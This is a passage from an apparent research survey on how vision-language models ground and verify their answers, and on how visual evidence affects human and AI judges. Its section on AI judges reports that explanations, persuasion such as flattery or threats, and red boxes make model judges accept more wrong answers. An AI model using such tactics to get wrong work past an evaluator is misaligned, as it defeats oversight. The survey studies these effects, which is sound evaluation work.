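1. The VLM calculates how likely it would be to write the claim when given the picture, and again when given a black image. The score is the difference between the two average log-likelihoods.
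2. If the score falls in a borderline range, the VLM repeats the calculation with five overlapping crops. The highest likelihood from the crops or the full picture then replaces the original one.
3. The system asserts the claim if the final score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

Suppose the log-likelihood of the cup claim is −1.8 with the picture and −2.0 with the black image, for a score of 0.2. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the system examines crops of the picture. A crop that enlarges the cup raises the log-likelihood to −1.3 and the score to 0.7, so the system asserts the claim.

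The first step works like the blank-image tests described earlier, but it measures a change in likelihood rather than in the answer. A variant blacks out only the region that should contain the object. On 800 true claims, hiding the object lowered the log-likelihood by 0.109 on average, while hiding an irrelevant area of the same size did not. But hiding the object had the larger effect in only 67% of cases, so the comparison is much less reliable for a single claim than on average.

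BCEA sets the threshold using a calibration set of claims already labelled true or false. For each of 17 candidate thresholds, it counts the false claims that would pass and calculates a cautious upper limit on the error rate. It then picks the lowest threshold whose limit is within the user's target. This takes a lot of data, because even if every claim that passes is true, at least 49 must pass to certify an error rate of 10%, and 101 to certify 5%.

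Xu and colleagues tested BCEA with LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 claims about whether an object was present. They split the claims into calibration and test halves in 300 different ways. The table shows the average share of claims the system asserted.

| Target error rate | No closer look (%) | BCEA (%) | Closer look with the old threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 6 | 47 |
| 10% | 23 | 32 | 60 |
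| 20% | 28 | 42 | 80 |

The last column shows the results of adding the closer look but keeping the threshold calibrated without it. Coverage was much higher, but the error rate exceeded the target in all 300 divisions, because crops can only raise a score and they raise the scores of some false claims too. BCEA avoids this by calibrating the threshold on the scores after the closer look. It did worse than plain abstention at the 5% target because this version also chose among seven borderline ranges. Having more options makes it more likely that an unsafe one will look safe by chance, so the upper limits have to be stricter.

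### What the guarantee covers

With 90% probability, calibration produces a threshold that keeps the long-run share of false claims among those asserted at or below the target. This guarantee applies to asserted claims overall, not to any single claim or kind of claim. For example, a system that is very reliable about large objects could meet the target even if its error rate for small objects were far above it.

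The guarantee also requires the calibration claims and the later ones to be independent draws from the same source, which is why Xu and colleagues used one claim per image. A system calibrated on ordinary photographs would have no guarantee on blurred ones taken by blind people. The developer must also choose the crops, the possible borderline ranges and the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.

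BCEA also worked on claims that LLaVA-1.5 made in its own descriptions of pictures. Of these claims, 20.6% were false. At a target of 10%, the system could assert 34% of the claims, compared with 24% without the closer look. But the test checked only whether the objects mentioned were present, not their colours, number or arrangement.

### Objects and the relations between them

Suppose a picture shows a cup to the left of a plate. Blacking out the picture makes "the cup is to the left of the plate" less likely, because the VLM no longer has an image of a cup or a plate. It makes "the cup is to the right of the plate" less likely for the same reason. The score therefore indicates that both objects are present but gives almost no information about which is on the left. On 996 left/right claims, half of them true, the score's AUROC was 0.574.

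Xu and colleagues got a better score by comparing the picture with its mirror image. Mirroring keeps both objects but reverses their order, so a true claim about their order becomes false and its likelihood should fall, while a false claim becomes true and its likelihood should rise. This raised the AUROC to 0.765, which means a false claim still outscored a true one in nearly a quarter of pairs.

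This method works for only some kinds of claim. Turning pictures upside down to check "above" and "below" gave an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, which Xu and colleagues attribute to upside-down scenes being unfamiliar to the model. They also found no change to the picture that helped with counting, colour or relative size, and scores for these stayed close to chance. The system abstains on almost all such claims, which is safe but leaves many ordinary questions unanswered.

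### Good grounding with wrong answers

Physics problems are a harder test because a model has to connect what it reads in a diagram to the right object and then reason from it. In *PhysAlign*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) marked places in the diagrams and text of 986 problems and asked ten models what each marked item referred to. The models did not have to find these places. In one diagram, a cable holds up a rod, and the letter T appears beside the cable. The model should link T, the tension, to the cable instead of the rod. "Grounding accuracy" here is the share of such links that are right.

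All ten models had higher grounding accuracy on problems they solved than on problems they got wrong, but for nine of them the gap was only 0.3 to 5.7 percentage points. The tenth, Gemma4-26B, had a gap of 21 points, but it earned only 0.23% of the available marks for solving the problems, so it almost certainly solved too few for a reliable comparison.

The last column shows what these gaps mean for a single answer. It gives the probability that a model solved a problem if it made one link correctly, assuming it solves half of its problems overall.

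| Model | Links right, problem wrong (%) | Links right, problem solved (%) | Chance of a right answer after one correct link (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.1 | 92.4 | 50.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.1 | 85.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.5 | 87.9 | 50.7 |
| GLM46V-flash | 58.3 | 64.0 | 52.3 |

A correct link barely changes the odds that the answer is right, because the models make most links correctly even on problems they fail to solve. A model can read the diagram properly and still choose the wrong law or make an algebra mistake. An incorrect link is not a reliable sign of a wrong answer either, since GPT-6 Astra got 14.5% of the links wrong on problems it solved. An incorrect link can still cause a wrong answer. In one problem, a cylinder of mass *m* slides down a wedge of mass *M*, and Qwen3.5-9B assigned *M* to the cylinder. Using that mass would give the energy lost as *Mgh*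 instead of *mgh*.

The correlation may also have little to do with how the models reached their answers. Easier problems may have both clearer diagrams and simpler solutions, which would produce a gap even if grounding had no effect. The models solved the problems and made the links in separate conversations, so a correct link does not show that the model used it to solve the problem. Liang and colleagues therefore describe the association without drawing a causal conclusion.

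### Whether a model can check its own statements

A model that compared each statement in its reasoning with the picture could catch some mistakes before answering. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested this by inserting a false sentence at the start of a model's reasoning, such as one giving the wrong colour for a cap. The model then continued reasoning with the picture still available. For comparison, they also inserted a true sentence, or a neutral one about examining the image carefully.

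They tested ten open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on 3,000 questions, divided equally between everyday scenes, charts and mathematics problems shown as images. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with the true one, so a failure was unlikely to mean that the model could not make out the relevant detail.

| Average across ten models | Everyday scenes (%) | Charts (%) | Mathematics (%) |
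|---|---|---|---|
| Right after a neutral sentence | 94.3 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Right after a false sentence | 49.8 | 69.1 | 77.6 |
| Gave the answer the false sentence implied | 46.0 | 19.8 | 14.3 |

On everyday scenes, the models recovered from the false sentence only half the time on average, with rates ranging from 16% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84% for Gemma-4-26B. Uncertainty about the picture does not explain this, because average recovery was still only 47.5% on questions that a model had originally answered with a probability above 0.99. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the picture with a written description containing the same fact, recovery rose from 50% to 86%, so the models corrected the false statement much more often from text than from an image.

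The models also kept attending to the relevant object when they adopted the false statement. In MiMo-VL-7B, attention was 3.9 times as dense on that object as elsewhere in the picture when the model adopted the statement and 3.8 times when it recovered, so a heatmap would have looked equally good in both cases. Starting the false sentence with "Looking at the image" made nearly every model less likely to recover, so a written claim to have looked is a poor sign that a model has checked anything.

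Telling the models to check the statement against the image improved recovery on everyday scenes for all ten models, by 2 to 15 points. But it also led some models to reject true statements. When given this instruction and a true statement about a chart, Qwen3.6-35B kept its correct answer only 80% of the time.

Training worked better. Lyu and colleagues trained InternVL3.5-8B on examples of reasoning that uses the picture to correct a false statement. Recovery across the three kinds of question rose from 61.1% to 88.4%, compared with 69.6% after training on the same questions with true statements. The model also improved on false sentences that began "Looking at the image", which were not in its training examples.

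These tests used planted mistakes about details the models could make out. When a model writes something false because it misread the picture, checking the picture again may repeat the misreading.

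## How visual evidence changes the judgement of people and AI judges

When a system answers a question, the person who asked it or an AI judge has to decide whether to accept the answer. Developers now use AI judges to score answers in training and evaluation. Visual evidence could help people and AI judges catch mistakes, but a neat box drawn on the image could also make a wrong answer look as if someone had checked it.

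### Accepting more answers without judging them better

To measure how visual evidence changes judgements, a study needs to compare judgements of the same answers with and without the evidence. It also needs to report results for right and wrong answers separately, because overall accuracy can hide a large change.

| What the judges see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgements |
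|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Answer with a box | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70 of 100 |

The judges are right 70% of the time with or without boxes, but with boxes they accept 20 wrong answers instead of 10. If the system were more accurate, the same behaviour would make boxes seem to improve the judgements. Suppose 90 of the 100 answers were right and the judges accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Boxes would then raise the number of correct judgements from 62 to 78, even though the judges would still accept twice as many wrong answers (four instead of two).

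Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates two possible effects. Imagine that each answer gives a judge some impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the judge accepts every answer above a certain line. Evidence might make right answers stand out more clearly from wrong ones, or it might just lower the line. Two measures tell these apart:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

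c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily. In the example, the boxes lowered c from 0.29 to −0.29 but left d′ at about 1.1, so the judges became more accepting without getting better at spotting wrong answers.

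Many studies also ask participants how much they trust a system or how helpful they found its explanations. These ratings are weaker evidence than the judgements themselves, because people can find an explanation helpful even when it misleads them.

### Predicting when a model will fail

Early experiments tested whether explanations help people anticipate a VQA model's mistakes. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers an image and a question, and asked them to predict whether a 2016 model would answer correctly. Each of the 280 workers saw 100 images, all with the same question, such as "What color is the umbrella?" Some also saw a heatmap of the model's attention, a GradCAM heatmap, or a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden.

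Workers who had no help correctly predicted whether the model would be right 62.7% of the time, only slightly better than the 58.3% they would have got by always predicting that it would be. None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference, but feedback did. When workers learned after each of the first 50 predictions whether the model had been right, their accuracy on the other 50 was 13.1 percentage points higher.

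In a harder version of the task, workers had to predict the model's exact answer. Feedback raised their accuracy from 21.3% to 51.1%, but the explanations again brought no significant improvement. The workers had learned patterns in the model's answers, such as its answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed.

The heatmaps may have contained information that people could not use. A small neural network that received the question and the GradCAM heatmap predicted failures with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 65% for one that received the question and ordinary image features. But these networks learned from most of a large dataset, while each worker had 50 examples. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

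Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, got a more positive result with a model from 2017. They divided 90 participants into six groups of 15. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw heatmaps, highlighted objects, boxes with descriptions, or all of these. One group could also redraw the heatmap and see how the model's answer changed. The participants made 10,513 predictions in total about whether the model would answer correctly.

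The groups that saw explanations predicted better overall, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001, compared with p = 0.061 when it was right). These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the chi-squared test treats every prediction as independent, although each participant made dozens or even hundreds. Some of the gain may also have come from participants being more willing to predict failure, which would help only on the questions the model got wrong.

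Participants rated how helpful each explanation was before they made their prediction. Higher ratings were associated with better predictions when the model was right, but with worse predictions when it was wrong.

### Heatmaps of different quality

If people used heatmaps to decide how far to trust a model, a nonsensical heatmap should make them more cautious. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,058 participants. Participants guessed a person's age from a photograph, a simpler task than VQA but one that also requires people to combine their own view of an image with a model's output.

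Everyone who received a prediction got it from the same model, and only what was shown with it varied. Some saw that model's heatmap, which usually highlighted the eyes and wrinkles. Others saw a heatmap from a faulty model that had learned to rely on background brightness, or a random heatmap that highlighted areas near the edge of the photograph.

| What participants saw | Average error (years) |
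|---|---|
| Photograph alone | 10.0 |
| Photograph and prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction with the model's own heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction with the faulty model's heatmap | 8.5 |
| Prediction with a random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Prediction from an AI introduced as "Pat", with a picture | 8.0 |

The model's prediction helped people guess, but the differences between the heatmaps' effects were not statistically significant. Giving the model a name and a face worked as well as showing people an accurate heatmap. The heatmaps also had no significant effect on trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the prediction.

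The trial could have missed modest effects on trust. Its confidence intervals are consistent with accurate heatmaps moving guesses up to 1.1 years closer to the model's prediction, and random ones moving them up to 1.5 years further away. But it does rule out the possibility that an obviously bad heatmap makes most people disregard the model. Participants rated the random heatmaps 4.7 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.4 for the accurate ones. One participant said the model did "a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with its guesses because the ages sounded mostly right.

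*HIVE* (2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers, including GradCAM heatmaps and methods that match parts of an image to typical examples, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations led people to trust even incorrect predictions and did not help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. In signal detection terms, this resembles a lower c without a higher d′.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's questionnaire for asking for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people interpret differently. It also objects that HIVE hid how strongly each matched example counted towards the model's decision. This second objection applies to the matching methods, so it does not undermine the results for heatmaps.

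### When the region contains the answer

Documents offer a better chance of checking an answer, because the evidence is often the answer itself in print. Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, took advantage of this with a system called CoExVQA, which answers a question in four steps:

1. It encodes the page and the question, and produces a heatmap of the parts that seem relevant.
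2. It uses the heatmap to draw a box where it expects to find the answer.
3. It crops the page to that box and enlarges the crop.
4. It writes the answer using only the crop and the question.

The rest of the page can influence where the box goes, but not how the model reads what is inside. This makes the box much more likely to be faithful evidence than one that a model draws alongside its answer. But the model can still guess from the question. In one example, when asked for the total on a bill, it chose a region with no readable text and answered "$1,000.00", although the correct total was 262.05.

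The restriction makes the system less accurate. On PFL-DocVQA, a large set of questions about documents, CoExVQA got 61% of answers exactly right. A comparable model that reads the whole page, divided into eight times as many patches, got 80%. Misplaced boxes account for a large part of the errors. On another dataset, DocVQA, the box covered an average of 70% of the printed answer's area when CoExVQA was right and 13% when it was wrong. A person who can recognise a badly placed box might therefore catch many of the mistakes.

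Indrehus and colleagues tested how visual evidence affects people's judgement with 17 volunteers, 11 of them students, who made 204 judgements. In the first half of the study, participants saw the page, the heatmap, the box and the model's answer for six questions. They accepted 88% of the right answers and rejected 91% of the wrong ones. In the second half, they saw six more examples without the model's answer and answered the questions themselves. They gave the correct answer 88% of the time when the model had been right, and 15% when it had been wrong.

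No one in the study saw the page and the answer without the box. Someone who can read a bill may notice a wrong total without help, so it is unclear how much the box contributed to the 91%. That figure also comes from only two wrong answers, each judged by all 17 people.

Indrehus and colleagues take the 15% as a sign that poor evidence does not create false confidence, and participants did report much lower confidence in these cases (3.4 out of 7, compared with 6.4). But the 15% could also mean that the misplaced box kept participants from finding the correct answer. Although this part of the study was called "answering with explanations only", participants also had the document, and the correct answer may have been legible elsewhere on the page.

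Participants found the box more useful than the heatmap. On average, they rated their agreement at 6 out of 7 that the box helped them verify answers, but only 3.7 that the heatmap matched where they would have looked. They also agreed, at 5.8 out of 7, that they would double-check an answer even when its evidence looked strong, but the study did not measure whether they did.

### Judging an answer without seeing the image

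A box drawn on an image doesn't help people who cannot see the image, such as blind people, who usually have to rely on the model's written explanation. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judge such explanations and whether an automatic quality score helps.

He and colleagues give an example in which a VLM is asked what time of day a photograph shows. The VLM answered "noon" and explained that the building had a clock and that the shadows showed the sun at its highest. The correct answer was "afternoon". The explanation left out the time on the clock, and the detail about the shadows was false. They designed two scores to detect these two kinds of flaw.

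Visual fidelity measures whether the details are true. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes/no questions, such as whether the building has a clock, and answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers, which was 0.50 for this explanation.

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation rules out other answers. A program removes any mention of the possible answers from the explanation, and a language model estimates how strongly the remaining text implies each one:

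contrastiveness = *p*(text implies the model's answer) / sum of *p*(text implies each possible answer)

The text implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01, so its contrastiveness was 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives a combined score of 0.29.

He and colleagues recruited participants through the research platform Prolific, with 30 people per condition for each of two datasets. Participants saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was right. Some also saw one or more quality scores. One group saw a random number instead, to check whether any score at all would change their judgements.

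On the A-OKVQA dataset, adding the combined score to the explanation raised the accuracy of participants' judgements by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone. Participants believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected right answers 5.3 points less often. Because both kinds of error fell, greater caution alone cannot explain the improvement. Other versions of the score helped less. Results on VizWiz, a collection of blind people's questions, followed a similar pattern.

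The scores helped because they gave participants information about the image that they did not have. Participants used the same numbers in almost the same way when the label was changed from "visual fidelity" to "AI confidence". They did better when the scores more closely matched the actual chance that an answer was right, and this match accounted for about 60% of the variation in accuracy between the displays tested. A written description of which details GPT-4o had confirmed helped about as much as a number for visual fidelity, and sometimes slightly more, but a written description of contrastiveness made people less accurate.

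Every group in the study saw an explanation, so the results show that a score makes explanations safer, but not that an explanation with a score is better than the answer alone. The accuracy figures also leave out every judgement marked "unsure", and a score could have changed which answers people were willing to judge.

He and colleagues leave testing with blind and low-vision people to future work. Their participants were similar in that they couldn't check the picture. But someone who asks about a packet in their own kitchen may know what it probably contains, can take another photograph, and bears the consequences of a mistake.

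### Why the human studies disagree

The studies gave participants different information and tasks, and did not all compare their displays with the same alternative.

| Study | Could participants see the image? | Did they see the model's answer first? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Yes | No | No explanation |
| Alipour and colleagues | Yes | No | No explanation |
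| Chu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Prediction alone |
| Indrehus and colleagues | Yes | In half of the study | None |
| He and colleagues | No | Yes | Explanation without a score, or with a random one |

Predicting whether a model will fail is harder than checking its answer. If a heatmap highlights an umbrella, the model is probably using the right part of the image, but the heatmap doesn't show whether it will answer "red" or "blue". Once the model has answered "blue", anyone who can see that the umbrella is red can reject the answer, with or without the heatmap. The two studies of failure prediction therefore measure how well people understand a model, which is only loosely related to how well they would check its answers.

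A display also has to give people information they don't already have. In the age-guessing trial, everyone could already see the wrinkles that the heatmap highlighted, and the heatmap did not show what age those wrinkles suggested. A box on a crowded page can save people a long search. The scores used by He and colleagues summarised a check of an image that participants couldn't see, and produced the clearest improvement of any display in these studies.

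The same difference may explain why Alipour and colleagues found a benefit from explanations when Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not. Some explanations in the later study combined the model's attention with boxes and descriptions written by people, so they included reliable information about the picture as well as clues about the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every prediction, which gave them a chance to learn what a bad explanation looked like. Feedback cannot be the whole reason, since in the earlier study explanations had no significant benefit beyond that of feedback.

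None of these experiments separately measured how often people accept a current VLM's correct and incorrect answers to questions about photographs, with and without a box. The closest test used AI judges.

### AI judges and the red box

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 VLMs as judges with a benchmark called JUPE. Each judge received an image, a question and a proposed answer, but was not given the correct answer. It rated the proposed answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers varied only the explanation that came with the answer. Because all the judges were models, the results are not evidence of how people would behave.

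The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that often cause hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini proposed the answers, and 96 of them were wrong. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw the answer alone, but only 29.7% when a plain explanation came with it. Their rejection rate for right answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate overall even though it rejected fewer wrong answers.

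With a plain explanation, c fell by an average of 0.39, while d′ rose by only 0.04, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The explanations made the judges more accepting without clearly changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that used persuasion techniques, such as flattery or threats, had about the same effect as plain ones.

The judges became more accepting only when the explanation fitted the proposed answer. Generic text about "key visual elements" made them slightly less accepting, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much less accepting.

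To test visual evidence, Cai and colleagues took a separate set of 120 questions about everyday scenes from GQA and gave each one a right and a wrong answer. Every answer named an object in the picture. Twelve judges saw the answer alone, with a plain explanation, or with the explanation and a red box around the named object. The prompt described the box as "Candidate Visual Evidence". The last three columns of the table are calculated from the average rejection rates.

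| What the judges saw | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) | Correct judgements (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 73.0 | 13.7 | 79.7 | 1.71 | −0.24 |
| With a plain explanation | 57.5 | 4.0 | 76.8 | 1.94 | −0.78 |
| With an explanation and a red box | 50.3 | 3.6 | 73.4 | 1.81 | −0.90 |

Adding the box to the explanation lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by a further 7.2 points and for right answers by only 0.4 points. In the last row, the judges accepted about half of the wrong answers.

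The box correctly surrounded the object the answer named, but that object was not always the one the question asked about. Suppose someone asks what is to the left of a lamp, and the proposed answer is "a chair" when it should be "a table". The box shows only that there is a chair in the picture. To check the answer, a judge has to look at where the chair is in relation to the lamp, but the box draws attention to the chair alone.

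The effect varied greatly between judges. Gemma 3-4B rejected 69.7% of the wrong answers shown alone and 24.4% of those shown with an explanation and a box, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell only from 92.5% to 91.7%. For three of the four proprietary models, adding the box to the explanation slightly increased the rejection of wrong answers. Cai and colleagues ran the judges with little or no extended reasoning, so stronger models that reason for longer may well be harder to mislead. They did not test a box without a written explanation, so the study does not show what the box would do by itself.

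Some instructions helped on the main set. On average, judges rejected more wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations when they were told to be conservative or to work out their own answer first. Telling them to be conservative raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point, so a developer would have to test that instruction with each judge.

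### Evidence that settles the question

Visual evidence can also improve AI judges. *Verification Mirage* (2026) used 40 medical images in which human annotators had drawn boxes around structures, and asked five models to judge opposing answers about where those structures were. The models became more selective when they were given a fact that came from the annotation and settled the question. Other correct facts about the image did not necessarily help.

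The crops that helped AI markers in McGinness's Physics Olympiad experiment are a similar case. They were in nearly the same place for every student, so they showed the markers what to read without suggesting that the answer was right. In JUPE, by contrast, a different proposed answer would have put the red box around a different object.

A practical test of a display is therefore to hide the model's answer and see whether someone can work out the right one from what remains. In one CoExVQA example, the question was how much an organisation had spent on publications in 1987. The model drew its box in the right place but misread 10,596 as 10,646. A reader who looked inside the box would have seen the correct number and rejected the answer. A heatmap over the eyes in an age-guessing task fails this test, as does a box around a chair when the question is about its position.

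Evidence can pass the test and still be wrong, because the region may contain the answer to a different question. Asked which company a letter mentioned, CoExVQA put its box around the title of a consumer test of Virginia Slims cigarettes. Someone who saw only that crop might accept the brand as the company, but the correct answer, Philip Morris U.S.A., was at the top of the page. Readers should therefore be able to see the whole page.

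The same applies to questions about a photograph. For a question about position, the display should include both objects. For a counting question, it should mark each object separately and keep the rest of the scene in view. When several objects could be the answer, marking all of them would avoid singling out the one the model chose. These suggestions are based on what a person needs to see to check the answer, but none of the studies tested them.

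A model that crops an image while it reasons may claim to see the target in a crop that doesn't contain it, as DeepEyes did. Users can catch this mistake by opening the crop. If they see only a statement that the model zoomed in and confirmed the colour, they can't check it, and the statement may make them trust the answer more.
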